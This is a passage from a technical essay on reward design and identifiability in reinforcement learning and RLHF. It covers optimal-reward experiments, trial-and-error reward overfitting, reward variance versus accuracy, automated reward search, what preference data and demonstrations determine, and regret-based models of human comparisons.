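| Eating plus a bonus for actions not taken recently | 408.7 |

The bonus kept the agent searching all its life. Potential shaping could not have done this, because it leaves the best policies unchanged. But in Sorg's longer runs, the agent with the bonus ate about 65% as much as one with a better memory, which kept track of where the worm could be. Designers may gain more from fixing an agent's limitation, when they can, than from changing its reward.

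A reward that compensates for an agent's limitation can also work in more than one environment. Sorg built a world with a dark room where the agent could not tell two cells apart. Penalising the agent for visiting places where its predictions failed raised its intake from 0.014 to 0.090 worms per step. In another world, where a fan blew the agent off course, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step with the same reward, 0.034 with the eating reward, and 0.081 with a reward tuned to that world.

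### What fitness data can identify

Fitness data record how well an agent performed after learning from each candidate reward. With unlimited runs, a researcher could use them to identify which rewards in a finite set train that agent best in the tested environments. The designer has to supply the fitness function before the search begins, so the data do not identify what anyone values.

Another of Sorg's experiments shows that the best reward for training can badly misrepresent what the designer values. The designer valued a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Worms were easy to find and eat, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it. Learning to do so took about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function gave a large reward for eating worms and a large penalty for eating fish, because the agent would not have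 had time to benefit from learning to fish. From 26,000 steps, it rewarded eating fish and penalized eating worms.

The designer's values were the same throughout, but anyone who inferred them from the reward for a lifetime of 20,000 steps would conclude that the designer strongly disliked fish. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) interprets a designed reward more carefully, as evidence about the true objective to be considered together with the environment for which the designer chose it.

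Users of RLHF have no fitness function F to start from, and searching for an agent-optimal reward would not give them one. A developer could use a learned reward as F and search for another reward to train on, but any mistakes in F would then affect which reward the search selects.

Limited data also make the highest-scoring candidate look better than it is. Suppose 5,000 candidates are equally good and the designer estimates the fitness of each from a few runs. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest estimate will be about 3.7 standard errors above that candidate's real average. Only fresh runs of that candidate can show how good it is.

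### Designing rewards by trial and error

Most designers search for a training reward by hand. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), surveyed 24 experienced practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. This method can overfit a reward to one learning algorithm or to its settings.

Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions in a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes and ranked them by the number of steps without hunger. They then lowered the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the reward functions again. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.07. Ignoring ties, this means that two randomly chosen reward functions kept the same order about 53.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

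A smaller test compared 107 rewards across four learning algorithms. Five of the six pairwise correlations between algorithms lay between −0.08 and 0.13. The sixth, for PPO and A2C, was 0.25, and the best reward for both was the performance measure itself.

Some of this disagreement may be noise, since each ranking used only ten runs per reward. In the most extreme case, a reward scored 232,055 with the DDQN algorithm and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but selecting the most extreme case had exaggerated it. The experiments also covered only one kind of task.

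Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train the best agent they could on this task. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the performance measure alone, but 97% of the participants added other rewards.

In 53% of cases, the final reward did not encode the task, because its optimal policy performed worse than the true optimum for at least one placement of food and water. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested only adjacent corners would have missed many of the errors.

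One participant reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty and gave it a reward of 1, while the worst, being both, got −1. Being hungry but not thirsty got 0.3, and being thirsty but not hungry got −0.35. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking of states seems sensible. Drinking earns 0.3 on every step, while a trip to the food risks −1 per step on the walk back. Most participants (83%) judged how good individual states were in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

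Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their rewards. They counted a participant as overfitting if a discarded reward beat the final choice by at least 20,000 on any one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN in favour of one that scored 1,031. The criterion is a generous one, because a poor result on one of the three algorithms was enough. It also leaves out the participant's own algorithm, for which the final choice may have been better.

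These results make it risky to choose a reward before choosing the algorithm. They also complicate comparisons between algorithms, because a reward that one team tuned for its own method may make a competing method perform worse.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

In RLHF, developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that even a perfectly accurate model can make training extremely slow. They measure how well a model separates the answers that a policy is likely to give by the reward variance, which for a prompt x is

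Var of r(x, y), with y drawn from π(· | x)

Suppose a policy gives answers A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. The true ranking, from best to worst, is A, B, C.

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs ranked correctly | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0 | −1 | 3 of 3 | 0.000025 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 of 3 | 0.25 |

The first model uses almost its whole range on an answer that never comes up. Policy gradient training adjusts an answer's score in proportion to its probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For A, this product is 0.5 × 0.005 = 0.0025 under the first model and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the second, so the second model, though less accurate, initially pushes the policy towards A 100 times as hard.

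Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this lower bound tenfold. They also prove that different starting policies can need different reward models, since a model that gives clearly different rewards to one policy's likely answers may give nearly equal rewards to another's. Both proofs assume exact gradients, and the second also assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every answer.

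Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, against six reward models, and used a stronger reward model in place of human judgement to supply the "true" reward. Five of the six ranked between 59% and 66% of pairs of Pythia's own answers correctly. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but Razin and colleagues had deliberately shrunk the gaps between its rewards. Training against it raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate models.

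In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. These correlations rest on a handful of models, including the doctored one, so they do not show that accuracy usually hurts. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

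Another test paired four public reward models with several language models, and the best reward model differed from one language model to another. The reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score each time, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly. Longer training on an imperfect reward model can also make the true reward level off or fall.

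In Singh and colleagues' terms, the language model is the agent, and its limit is the amount of training it receives. A reward model's accuracy measures its agreement with the true reward, while the variance of its rewards affects how quickly this particular agent can learn. A developer should therefore measure both on the policy's own answers, after putting the candidate reward models on a common scale. How much variance matters also depends on the method. Best-of-N sampling generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

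### Searching for rewards automatically

The first searches tried every candidate, which soon becomes impractical as rewards grow more complex. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, evolved small programs that computed rewards for Hungry-Thirsty, keeping those that led to higher fitness. The evolved rewards outperformed the best reward from the original search, partly because they were not limited to a fixed grid of values. Adding irrelevant inputs slowed the evolutionary search only slightly. Sorg developed a method that adjusts the reward by gradient ascent during the agent's lifetime.

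Language models can now write the candidate rewards as code. *R²E* (2026) describes Eureka as the landmark system. In Eureka, a language model proposes rewards, a training run tests them, and the model revises them based on the results. R²E gives parallel proposers different roles to keep the candidates varied. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) also trains the proposer, rewarding it according to how well the resulting policy performs in validation, so the proposer can learn from earlier rewards and improve later ones.

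Repeated training is the main computational burden. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the proposals as a tree search and finds better rewards for control tasks, but still needs many training runs. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, reduces training by screening candidates in three stages. Analytical rules first remove weak candidates without any training, short trials with a lightweight model then refine the rest, and only the candidates that remain receive full training. This approach depends on whether the early stages select the same rewards that full training would, and the results of Booth and colleagues are a reason to check that.

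A reward search can also optimize different kinds of fitness. *From Data to Rewards* (2025) looks for the reward whose trained policy assigns the highest probability to observed data, and derives exact solutions in special cases. Its experiments mostly used tabular data. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) uses search to improve the reward for training language models that answer using retrieved documents. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.374 before training, less than 0.02 higher after training without reward search, and 0.516 after training with it.

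In another run, a frozen 9-billion-parameter model did all the judging for training and validation, and the score rose from 0.418 to 0.521. This method takes little compute, but fitness depends entirely on one model's judgments. If the model makes systematic errors, the search may select rewards that exploit them.

Even a sound fitness function tests a reward only in the environments used in the search. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a search over twelve parameters that set an agent's innate drives. When the experimenters retrained the agent with a free reset action that was absent from the search, the shortcut broke the reward, as the title indicates. The definition of an agent-optimal reward doesn't rule out this failure, because it averages fitness only over the chosen environments. Designers who expect an agent to encounter new ways to cheat should include some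 in the search and keep others back for a final test.

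## Deciding how much of the reward must be recovered

Developers who have no fitness function to guide a search must recover a reward from data about what people want, but they seldom need to recover the whole reward. For example, a reward that assigns the wrong value to every step may still lead to the best route across a grid. To decide how much is enough, Skalse and colleagues propose working out which rewards would remain candidates given unlimited data, then checking whether the intended use gives the same result for all of them.

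### Matching the data to the use

Formally, a data source is a function f that turns the true reward into whatever unlimited data would reveal, such as the probability of every possible choice. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of that data can separate the two rewards. A use is another function, g, which turns a reward into the result someone wants, such as a best policy. The data suffice for the use if

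f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

for every pair of rewards. In other words, f sorts all rewards into groups that the data cannot separate, g sorts them into groups that are interchangeable in use, and every group of f must fit inside a group of g.

Four candidate rewards for answers A, B and C show how this works:

| Rewards for A, B, C | Log-odds from noisy raters (A over B, B over C) | Order from perfect raters | Best answer | B for certain, or an even chance of A or C? |
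|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | A, B, C | A | Equally good |
| 102, 101, 100 | 1, 1 | A, B, C | A | Equally good |
| 4, 2, 0 | 2, 2 | A, B, C | A | Equally good |
| 50, 1, 0 | 49, 1 | A, B, C | A | Even chance |

With noisy raters, only the top two rows are indistinguishable, and those rows agree on both the best answer and the gamble, so the raters' choices are enough for either use. With perfect raters, all four rows are indistinguishable, and the choices are enough to pick the best answer but not to decide on the gamble.

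Skalse and colleagues also prove that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous, so later processing cannot restore information that an earlier step discarded. Developers lose information this way if they collect many votes on each pair of answers but keep only the majority choice, because this reduces noisy choices to a ranking.

### Changes to a reward that leave the best policies alone

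In this framework a reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. Four kinds of change turn R into a new reward, R_new, with the same best policies in the same environment:

- Positive scaling: R_new = c · R, where c is greater than 0.
- Potential shaping: R_new(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here γ is the discount factor, and Φ gives each state a number called its potential, which must be 0 where the task ends.
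- Redistribution over successor states: for each state and action, R_new has the same average as R over the states that may come next.
- Free values: R_new equals R on every transition the agent can reach and takes any value elsewhere.

Potential shaping is the least obvious of these. Suppose an agent at Start can go straight to End or pass through Middle. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potentials are 2 at Start, 5 at Middle and 0 at End.

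| Transition | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to Middle | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle to End | 10 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |
| Start to End | 8 | 0 − 2 = −2 | 6 |

Shaping changes the return of the route through Middle from 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 to 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7, and the return of the direct route from 8 to 6. Both returns fall by 2, the potential of Start, so the route through Middle is still better by 1. The potential of Middle cancels out because the agent gains it on arrival and loses it on departure. In general, shaping lowers the value of each state by that state's potential and leaves every advantage unchanged.

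Shaping can, however, reverse the ranking of single steps. The step from Middle to End was originally worth 10 and the step from Start to End 8, but after shaping they are worth 5 and 6. A reward that leads to perfect behaviour can therefore be a badly misleading list of what people value.

The rule about the end of the task explains why raising the reward per move from −1 to +1 ruined the grid example. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to each move would be harmless if the last move gained 10 instead of 1. This change would be potential shaping, with a potential of −10 in every cell except the goal. The extra 9 on the last move makes up for the bonuses the agent gives up by finishing. In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every step is always harmless.

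Redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes is harmless only while their probabilities stay the same. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either room has the same average as 4 for red and −2 for blue. If the blue room becomes 90% likely, the averages are 1 and −1.4, so a reward learned under one set of probabilities may fail under another. Redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action.

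Changing the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards can change the best policy, even if the rewards stay in the same order. For example, a safe action might lead to outcome B, and a risky one to A or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1.5 and 0, the safe action has the higher expected reward, 1.5 versus 1. Lowering B's reward to 0.5 preserves the order but makes the risky action better, 1 versus 0.5.

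Whether a change matters depends on the use:

| Use | Positive scaling | Potential shaping | Redistribution | Uneven stretching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the best policies in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Can do harm |
| Ranking all policies in the same environment | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Can do harm |
| Training with a drift penalty of fixed weight | Can do harm | Harmless | Harmless | Can do harm |
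| Saying which of two single steps was better | Harmless | Can do harm | Can do harm | Harmless |
| Finding the best policies after the odds of each transition change | Harmless | Harmless | Can do harm | Can do harm |

Skalse has since proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order only if some combination of scaling, shaping and redistribution turns one into the other.

A "harmless" change here leaves the final result the same, but it can still affect how fast an agent learns. In an endless task, lowering every reward slightly is a kind of shaping, yet slightly negative rewards seem to have helped the Hungry-Thirsty agent explore.

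### What each kind of data determines

Skalse and colleagues work out what would remain undetermined about the reward given unlimited data from each of several sources. In the table, "equal-start shaping" means potential shaping in which all possible starting states have the same potential. The last column shows whether the data are enough to find the best policies in the same environment.

| Data | Left undetermined | Theorem | Enough? |
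|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Rewards of impossible transitions | 3.8 | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Equal-start shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions | 3.9 | Yes |
| Exact returns of whole trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 at every start; rewards of unreachable transitions | 3.7 | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of segments | At least positive scaling and rewards of impossible transitions; in some environments, any stretching that keeps the order and keeps zero at zero | 3.10 | Not always |
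| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least equal-start shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions | 3.11 | Not always |
| Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories | Equal-start shaping, positive scaling and rewards of unreachable transitions | 3.12 | Yes |
| Action values (Q) | Redistribution | 3.1 | Yes |
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state | 3.2 | Yes |
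| Noisily rational policy | Any potential shaping; redistribution | 3.3 | Yes |

Noisy comparisons of segments do best because the noise depends on the reward. Let b measure how consistently raters choose the segment with the higher return. Then

log-odds of preferring segment 1 to segment 2 = b · (return of segment 1 − return of segment 2)

The proof of Theorem 3.8 compares a one-step segment with an empty segment, whose return is 0. The reward for that step is then the log-odds of preferring it, divided by b. If b is 1 and raters prefer the step to the empty segment 73.1% of the time, its reward is 1. This comparison also fixes the constant that usually remains free.

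Real datasets may not contain any comparison like this one. If all clips have the same length, adding a constant to every step raises all their returns equally, so the constant can't be inferred from the choices. Comparing clips of different lengths can provide the missing information. On the grid, raters who judge by partial return should prefer a one-move clip to a two-move clip 73.1% of the time if each move earns −1, but only 26.9% of the time if each move earns +1. Developers of agents for tasks that can end early therefore have good reason to vary the length of their clips. Skalse and colleagues leave open exactly what the data determine when clips have a minimum and a maximum length.

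Raters' errors reveal the size of the gap between two segments' returns only if errors become rarer as the gap grows. Raters who picked the worse segment 10% of the time, no matter how much worse it was, would reveal only the order of the segments, just as perfect raters do.

The scale of the reward is fixed only if b is known. A preference of 73.1% fits a gap of 1 if b is 1, and a gap of 10 if b is 0.1, so the choices of careless raters with strong preferences look like those of careful raters with weak ones. The usual Bradley–Terry fit sets b to 1 by convention. If b is unknown, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories determine exactly as much about the reward as choices between lotteries do.

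How much perfect raters reveal depends on the environment. Suppose an agent can repeat either of two actions, with rewards of 1 and 1.9 and a discount factor of 0.9. Taking the smaller reward twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, which ties with taking the larger one once. That tie fixes the ratio between the rewards. At the other extreme, if the agent makes one rewarded move and then stays where it is for no reward, any positive reward for that move fits the raters' choices. Skalse later proved that if the discount factor was at least 0.5 and perfect raters could rank every conceivable trajectory, including those the environment does not allow, their rankings would determine everything about the reward except positive scaling and equal-start shaping.

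A ranking of whole trajectories is enough to identify the best policy in a deterministic environment, because that policy follows the highest-ranked trajectory. The ranking can fail to identify it when actions have uncertain results, as with the safe and risky actions above.

### A free constant for every prompt

For a language model, each prompt is a possible starting state. Theorem 3.9 assumes that raters compare trajectories with different starting states, which constrains the potentials of those states relative to one another. Comparisons within a single prompt don't provide this constraint, so each prompt has its own free constant.

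Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. They prove that equivalent rewards give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy under the drift penalty. The first result is the cancellation already seen with answers A, B and C. The second follows from the form of the best policy:

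π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where π_ref is the starting model, β is the weight of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities of all answers to prompt x add up to 1. Adding a constant to every answer's reward multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example about whether to keep or replace an engine. Each mileage level corresponds to a prompt, and each action to an answer. Rawat computes the best policy for a given reward with a penalty weight of 0.5, then derives a reward from that policy.

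| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap between keeping and replacing is 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage under both rewards, so both lead to the same choices. But the original reward for keeping an engine is much higher at low mileage than at high mileage, while the recovered one is slightly higher at high mileage, so comparing the two "keep" rows in the recovered column gives the wrong order.

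Developers make the same mistake if they send every answer that scores below a fixed cut-off to a human reviewer, or pool answers to many prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones as training data. Some teams subtract a constant from each prompt's rewards so that they average zero. Each score then measures how much better or worse an answer is than the average answer to its own prompt, but not whether one prompt's answers are better than another's. If every answer to a medical question is dangerous and every answer to a cooking question is fine, both sets will still average zero. Developers need other evidence, such as comparisons across prompts, to find the difference.

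The same problem affects any feature that does not vary within a comparison. Liu and colleagues point out that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, comparisons identify only the weights that affect reward differences. Comparing answers to the same prompt can never identify the weight on prompt length. If a developer also matched all the pairs for answer length, the weight on answer length would be unidentifiable too, and the reward model's treatment of long answers would depend on the value training happened to give that weight.

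When developers look at an answer token by token, the same total reward can also be spread across the tokens in different ways. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, and extends the definition of equivalent rewards to include potential shaping without a discount. If an answer has three tokens with rewards of 0, 0 and 3, potentials of 0 for the prompt, 1 after the first token, 2 after the second and 0 at the end change the rewards to 1, 1 and 1 but keep the total at 3.

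Potential shaping can divide an answer's total reward among its tokens in any way, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial answer. Preferences between complete answers therefore cannot determine how much each word contributed to the reward. If a display colours the "good" and "bad" words of an answer by their learned rewards, the colours depend on how the model was built and trained as well as on the raters' preferences.

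### Scale and the drift penalty

The scale of the reward matters more for language models than it does for finding the best route on a grid. Without a penalty, doubling every reward leaves the best answer unchanged. With the penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many answers, and the size of the gaps decides how it does so. Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another gives

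new odds of A against B = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B) / β)

With a penalty weight of 1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4. Suppose the starting model gives A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. Training to the optimum raises A to 23% if the gap is 1 and to 45% if the gap is 2. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a gap of 1 raises A to more than 99.9%.

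The formula depends only on the ratio of the reward to β, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. Developers therefore don't need to know the reward's scale if they choose β by trying several values and measuring how far the policy moves and how good its answers are. The unknown scale becomes a problem when they reuse β with a different reward model. Suppose a company replaces hurried raters with careful ones who have the same preferences, and agreement on a typical pair rises from 73% to 88%. The fitted reward gap doubles from 1 to 2. If β stays the same, the new policy will drift further from the starting model.

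A single β also cannot correct for noise that varies by topic. If raters are consistent about arithmetic and erratic about poetry, the fitted reward gaps will be too large for arithmetic relative to poetry. Training will then change the model's arithmetic more than its poetry, even when the underlying preferences are equally strong.

### Recovering a reward from demonstrations

Long before RLHF, researchers tried to infer rewards from the behaviour of experts, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out that if every reward is zero, all policies are equally good, so the zero reward fits any demonstration. To choose among the many rewards that fit, their method picks one that separates the expert's policy from the alternatives as widely as possible. The demonstrations provide no evidence for this rule.

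Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming that the expert sometimes takes every action that is optimal, so any action the expert never takes must be worse. Even then, a new reward fits whenever there is a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

average of [R_new(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for the expert's actions and strict inequality for all others. Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward. The condition requires the other actions to fall short, but it does not limit by how much. An expert who never moves left from the centre of the grid might lose 0.01 by doing so, or 1,000.

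Mistakes make demonstrations more informative, as they do with comparisons. A noisily rational expert takes each action with probability proportional to exp(b · advantage). In the centre of the grid, where the advantage of moving right is 2 higher than that of moving left, an expert with b = 1 moves right 7.4 times as often as left. We can infer the advantages from these frequencies, but we can't detect potential shaping, because it leaves advantages unchanged. A noisy expert also eventually visits every reachable state, whereas a flawless expert may never enter large parts of the environment, so its demonstrations barely constrain the rewards there.

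Economists had reached a similar result by studying people who make repeated choices, such as when to replace a bus engine. They model the variation in those choices as the result of random influences that the researcher cannot see. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that a standard version of this model gives the same choice probabilities as a common model of noisily rational experts. In that setting, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) showed that choices determine the reward only up to a potential for each state. They also showed that assuming the reward for one action in each state is known removes the ambiguity. In the bus example, that action is replacing the engine, because the researcher takes its cost as given.

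Kang's proof of this result has three steps, with b set to 1 and the known reward set to 0. The logarithm of the ratio between two choice probabilities gives the difference between the two actions' values. For the known action, call it a₀, the value of each state must satisfy

V(s) = γ · average of V(s′) after a₀ − log π(a₀ | s)

which has exactly one solution. Once V is known, subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action's value leaves that action's reward. If the assumed reward for a₀ is wrong, the method still returns a reward that reproduces the expert's behaviour, so a good fit to the demonstrations does not confirm the assumption.

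Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the reward functions that fit a noisily rational policy. For any choice of state values, exactly one reward function of state and action produces those values and the observed policy. Counting unknowns makes this plausible. With nine states and four actions, the reward function has 36 entries, but the four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only 27 independent numbers. The remaining nine unknowns correspond to one value for each state.

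Cao and colleagues want the actual reward so that they can predict what people will do when circumstances change. They prove that observing two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or in different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the route through Middle is better than the direct route by 1 under both the original and the shaped rewards, so both predict the same choices. With a discount factor of 0.5, the direct route is better by 8 to 5 under the original reward and by 6 to 5 under the shaped one. An expert with this lower discount factor and b = 1 would take the direct route 20 times as often as the route through Middle under the original reward, but only 2.7 times as often under the shaped one.

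This works only if actions affect what happens next in varied enough ways. The two-state agent from earlier alternates between left and right whatever it does, so adding a constant to both rewards on the left never changes its choices, at any discount factor. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for two experts to determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues warn that small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the reward if the equations that combine the two experts are poorly conditioned, which can happen when the experts' situations are nearly alike.

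A fixed deadline can take the place of a second expert. As the deadline approaches, future rewards matter less, and the resulting change in the expert's behaviour helps separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that this identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward does not change over time, the reward at the deadline is known and the environment allows enough variety in the states the expert visits.

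When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, demonstrations and comparisons both determine the reward only up to an additive constant for each prompt. A noisily rational writer produces each answer with probability proportional to exp(b · r(x, y)), and adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. Demonstrations demand more of people, however, because writers would have to produce good and bad answers in these proportions, while raters only have to recognise the better of two existing answers.

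## Modelling what people judge when they compare two behaviours

The theorems about comparisons in the previous section assume that raters add up the rewards in each segment and tend to choose the larger total. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the agent's decisions were. If they are right, the usual fitting procedure learns something other than the reward.

### Partial return and regret

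Both accounts use the Bradley–Terry formula, but they give a segment different scores. Under the partial return model,

log-odds of preferring segment 1 = partial return of segment 1 − partial return of segment 2

Under the regret model, each step has a regret of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a), where the star means that the agent acts as well as possible from then on. This is the advantage with its sign reversed, so a best action has a regret of 0 and any other action has a positive regret. The regret of a segment is the sum over its steps, and

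log-odds of preferring segment 1 = regret of segment 2 − regret of segment 1

If actions have certain results and there is no discount, the values of the states in the middle of the segment cancel, which leaves

regret = V\*(start) − (partial return + V\*(end))

On the nine-cell grid, a clip of two moves from the centre to the goal has a regret of −2 − (−2 + 0) = 0. A clip of two moves from the centre to the bottom left corner has a regret of −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial return model predicts an even split. The regret model predicts that 98% of choices favour the clip that reaches the goal.

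Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car starts out safe but heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash is likely at the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −1 for a scrape and −100 for a crash. The first clip has a partial return of 0 and the second −1, so the partial return model predicts a preference for the first. But the first clip has a regret of 100, while the second has a regret of 0 if a scrape was the best possible outcome from its starting point.

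The two models agree when both segments start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. They disagree most when a segment stops before the consequences of its actions appear, or when luck makes a decision turn out better or worse than expected. If a lottery ticket costs 1 and pays 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000, buying it has a regret of 0.9 whether or not it wins. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also consider a model that counts luck. It scores a segment by the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus V\*(end) minus V\*(start). A winning ticket scores 99 and a losing one −1. Without chance, this score is the negative of the regret.

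### Why regret identifies the best policies

Knox and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret model, unlimited comparisons of segments of any fixed length identify the set of best policies. The argument has four steps:

1. A best-fitting reward reproduces the probability of every choice.
2. Raters prefer one segment to another more than half the time exactly when it has less regret. The fitted reward and the true reward therefore rank all segments in the same order.
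3. Regret is never negative, and it is 0 only if every action in the segment is a best action. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore the ones that contain only best actions, under either reward.
4. Every best action appears in some top-ranked segment, because the agent can follow it with other best actions. The two rewards therefore agree on the best actions in every state.

The proof uses only the ranking of the segments, so it works for perfect raters as well as noisy ones. It does not recover the reward. With Bradley–Terry noise of a known level, the choices determine the advantage of every action, as do the demonstrations of a noisily rational expert. Potential shaping and redistribution remain undetermined.

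### Three failures of partial return

Raters who judge by partial return can make the same choices under two reward functions with different optimal policies. Knox and colleagues find three ways this can happen.

If raters compare clips by the reward earned and never make mistakes, their choices do not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one loses 10 or wins 11 with equal probability. The risky action is better because it earns 0.5 on average. If the win is only 9, the average is −0.5 and the safe action is better. In both cases, these raters prefer winning to safety and safety to losing, so their choices are identical. Raters who judge by regret would favour both risky clips in the first case, even the one that loses, and the safe clip in the second.

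Short clips can cause the same problem even when nothing is random. Suppose an agent can leave a room in one step that earns −10, or take a longer way out in two steps that earn −4 each. The longer way is better, with a total of −8. If each of its steps earned −6, it would be worse, with a total of −12. Perfect raters who compare single steps prefer the longer way's steps to the −10 step in both cases, so their preferences can't show which way out is better.

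Comparing total rewards over clips of equal length also cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which matters in tasks that can end early, such as the grid. Regret depends on this constant. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of +1 per move, wandering forever is worth 10 and stepping into the goal is worth 1, so the step has a regret of 9. With a reward of −1 per move, stepping into the goal is optimal and has a regret of 0.

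If raters compare one-step clips by partial return, the discount factor also can't be inferred from their answers, because the partial return of one step is its reward. In the earlier example with the states Start, Middle and End, the route through Middle is better with a discount factor of 0.9, and the direct route is better with a factor of 0.5. Raters who compare the three steps by partial return give the same answers for both factors, whereas those who judge by regret prefer the step to Middle when the factor is 0.9 and the direct step when it is 0.5.

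These failures are consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons of segments of any length determine the reward of every possible step, because the theorem's conditions rule them out. It assumes Bradley–Terry noise, which reveals how much better winning is than safety. It allows segments of different lengths, which reveal any constant added to the reward, while Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length. It also takes the discount factor as given.

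The theorem still assumes that raters judge by partial return, which can be tested by having them compare clips of different lengths. If a one-move clip and a two-move clip on the grid both head straight for the goal, the partial return model predicts that 73% of choices favour the shorter one. Both clips have a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts an even split. A developer who fitted the partial return model to an even split would infer that each move towards the goal has a reward of 0.

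### How people chose in a delivery game

To compare the models on real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a van makes a delivery on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either event ended the game. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface. Hitting a roadblock cost another $1, and collecting a coin earned $1. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task or were not paying attention, 50 people and 1,812 preferences remained.

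The researchers knew the true reward, so they could calculate what each model predicted. They scored the predictions on choices they had not used to fit the scale of the reward, with the loss that developers use to fit reward models.

| Prediction | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every pair | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

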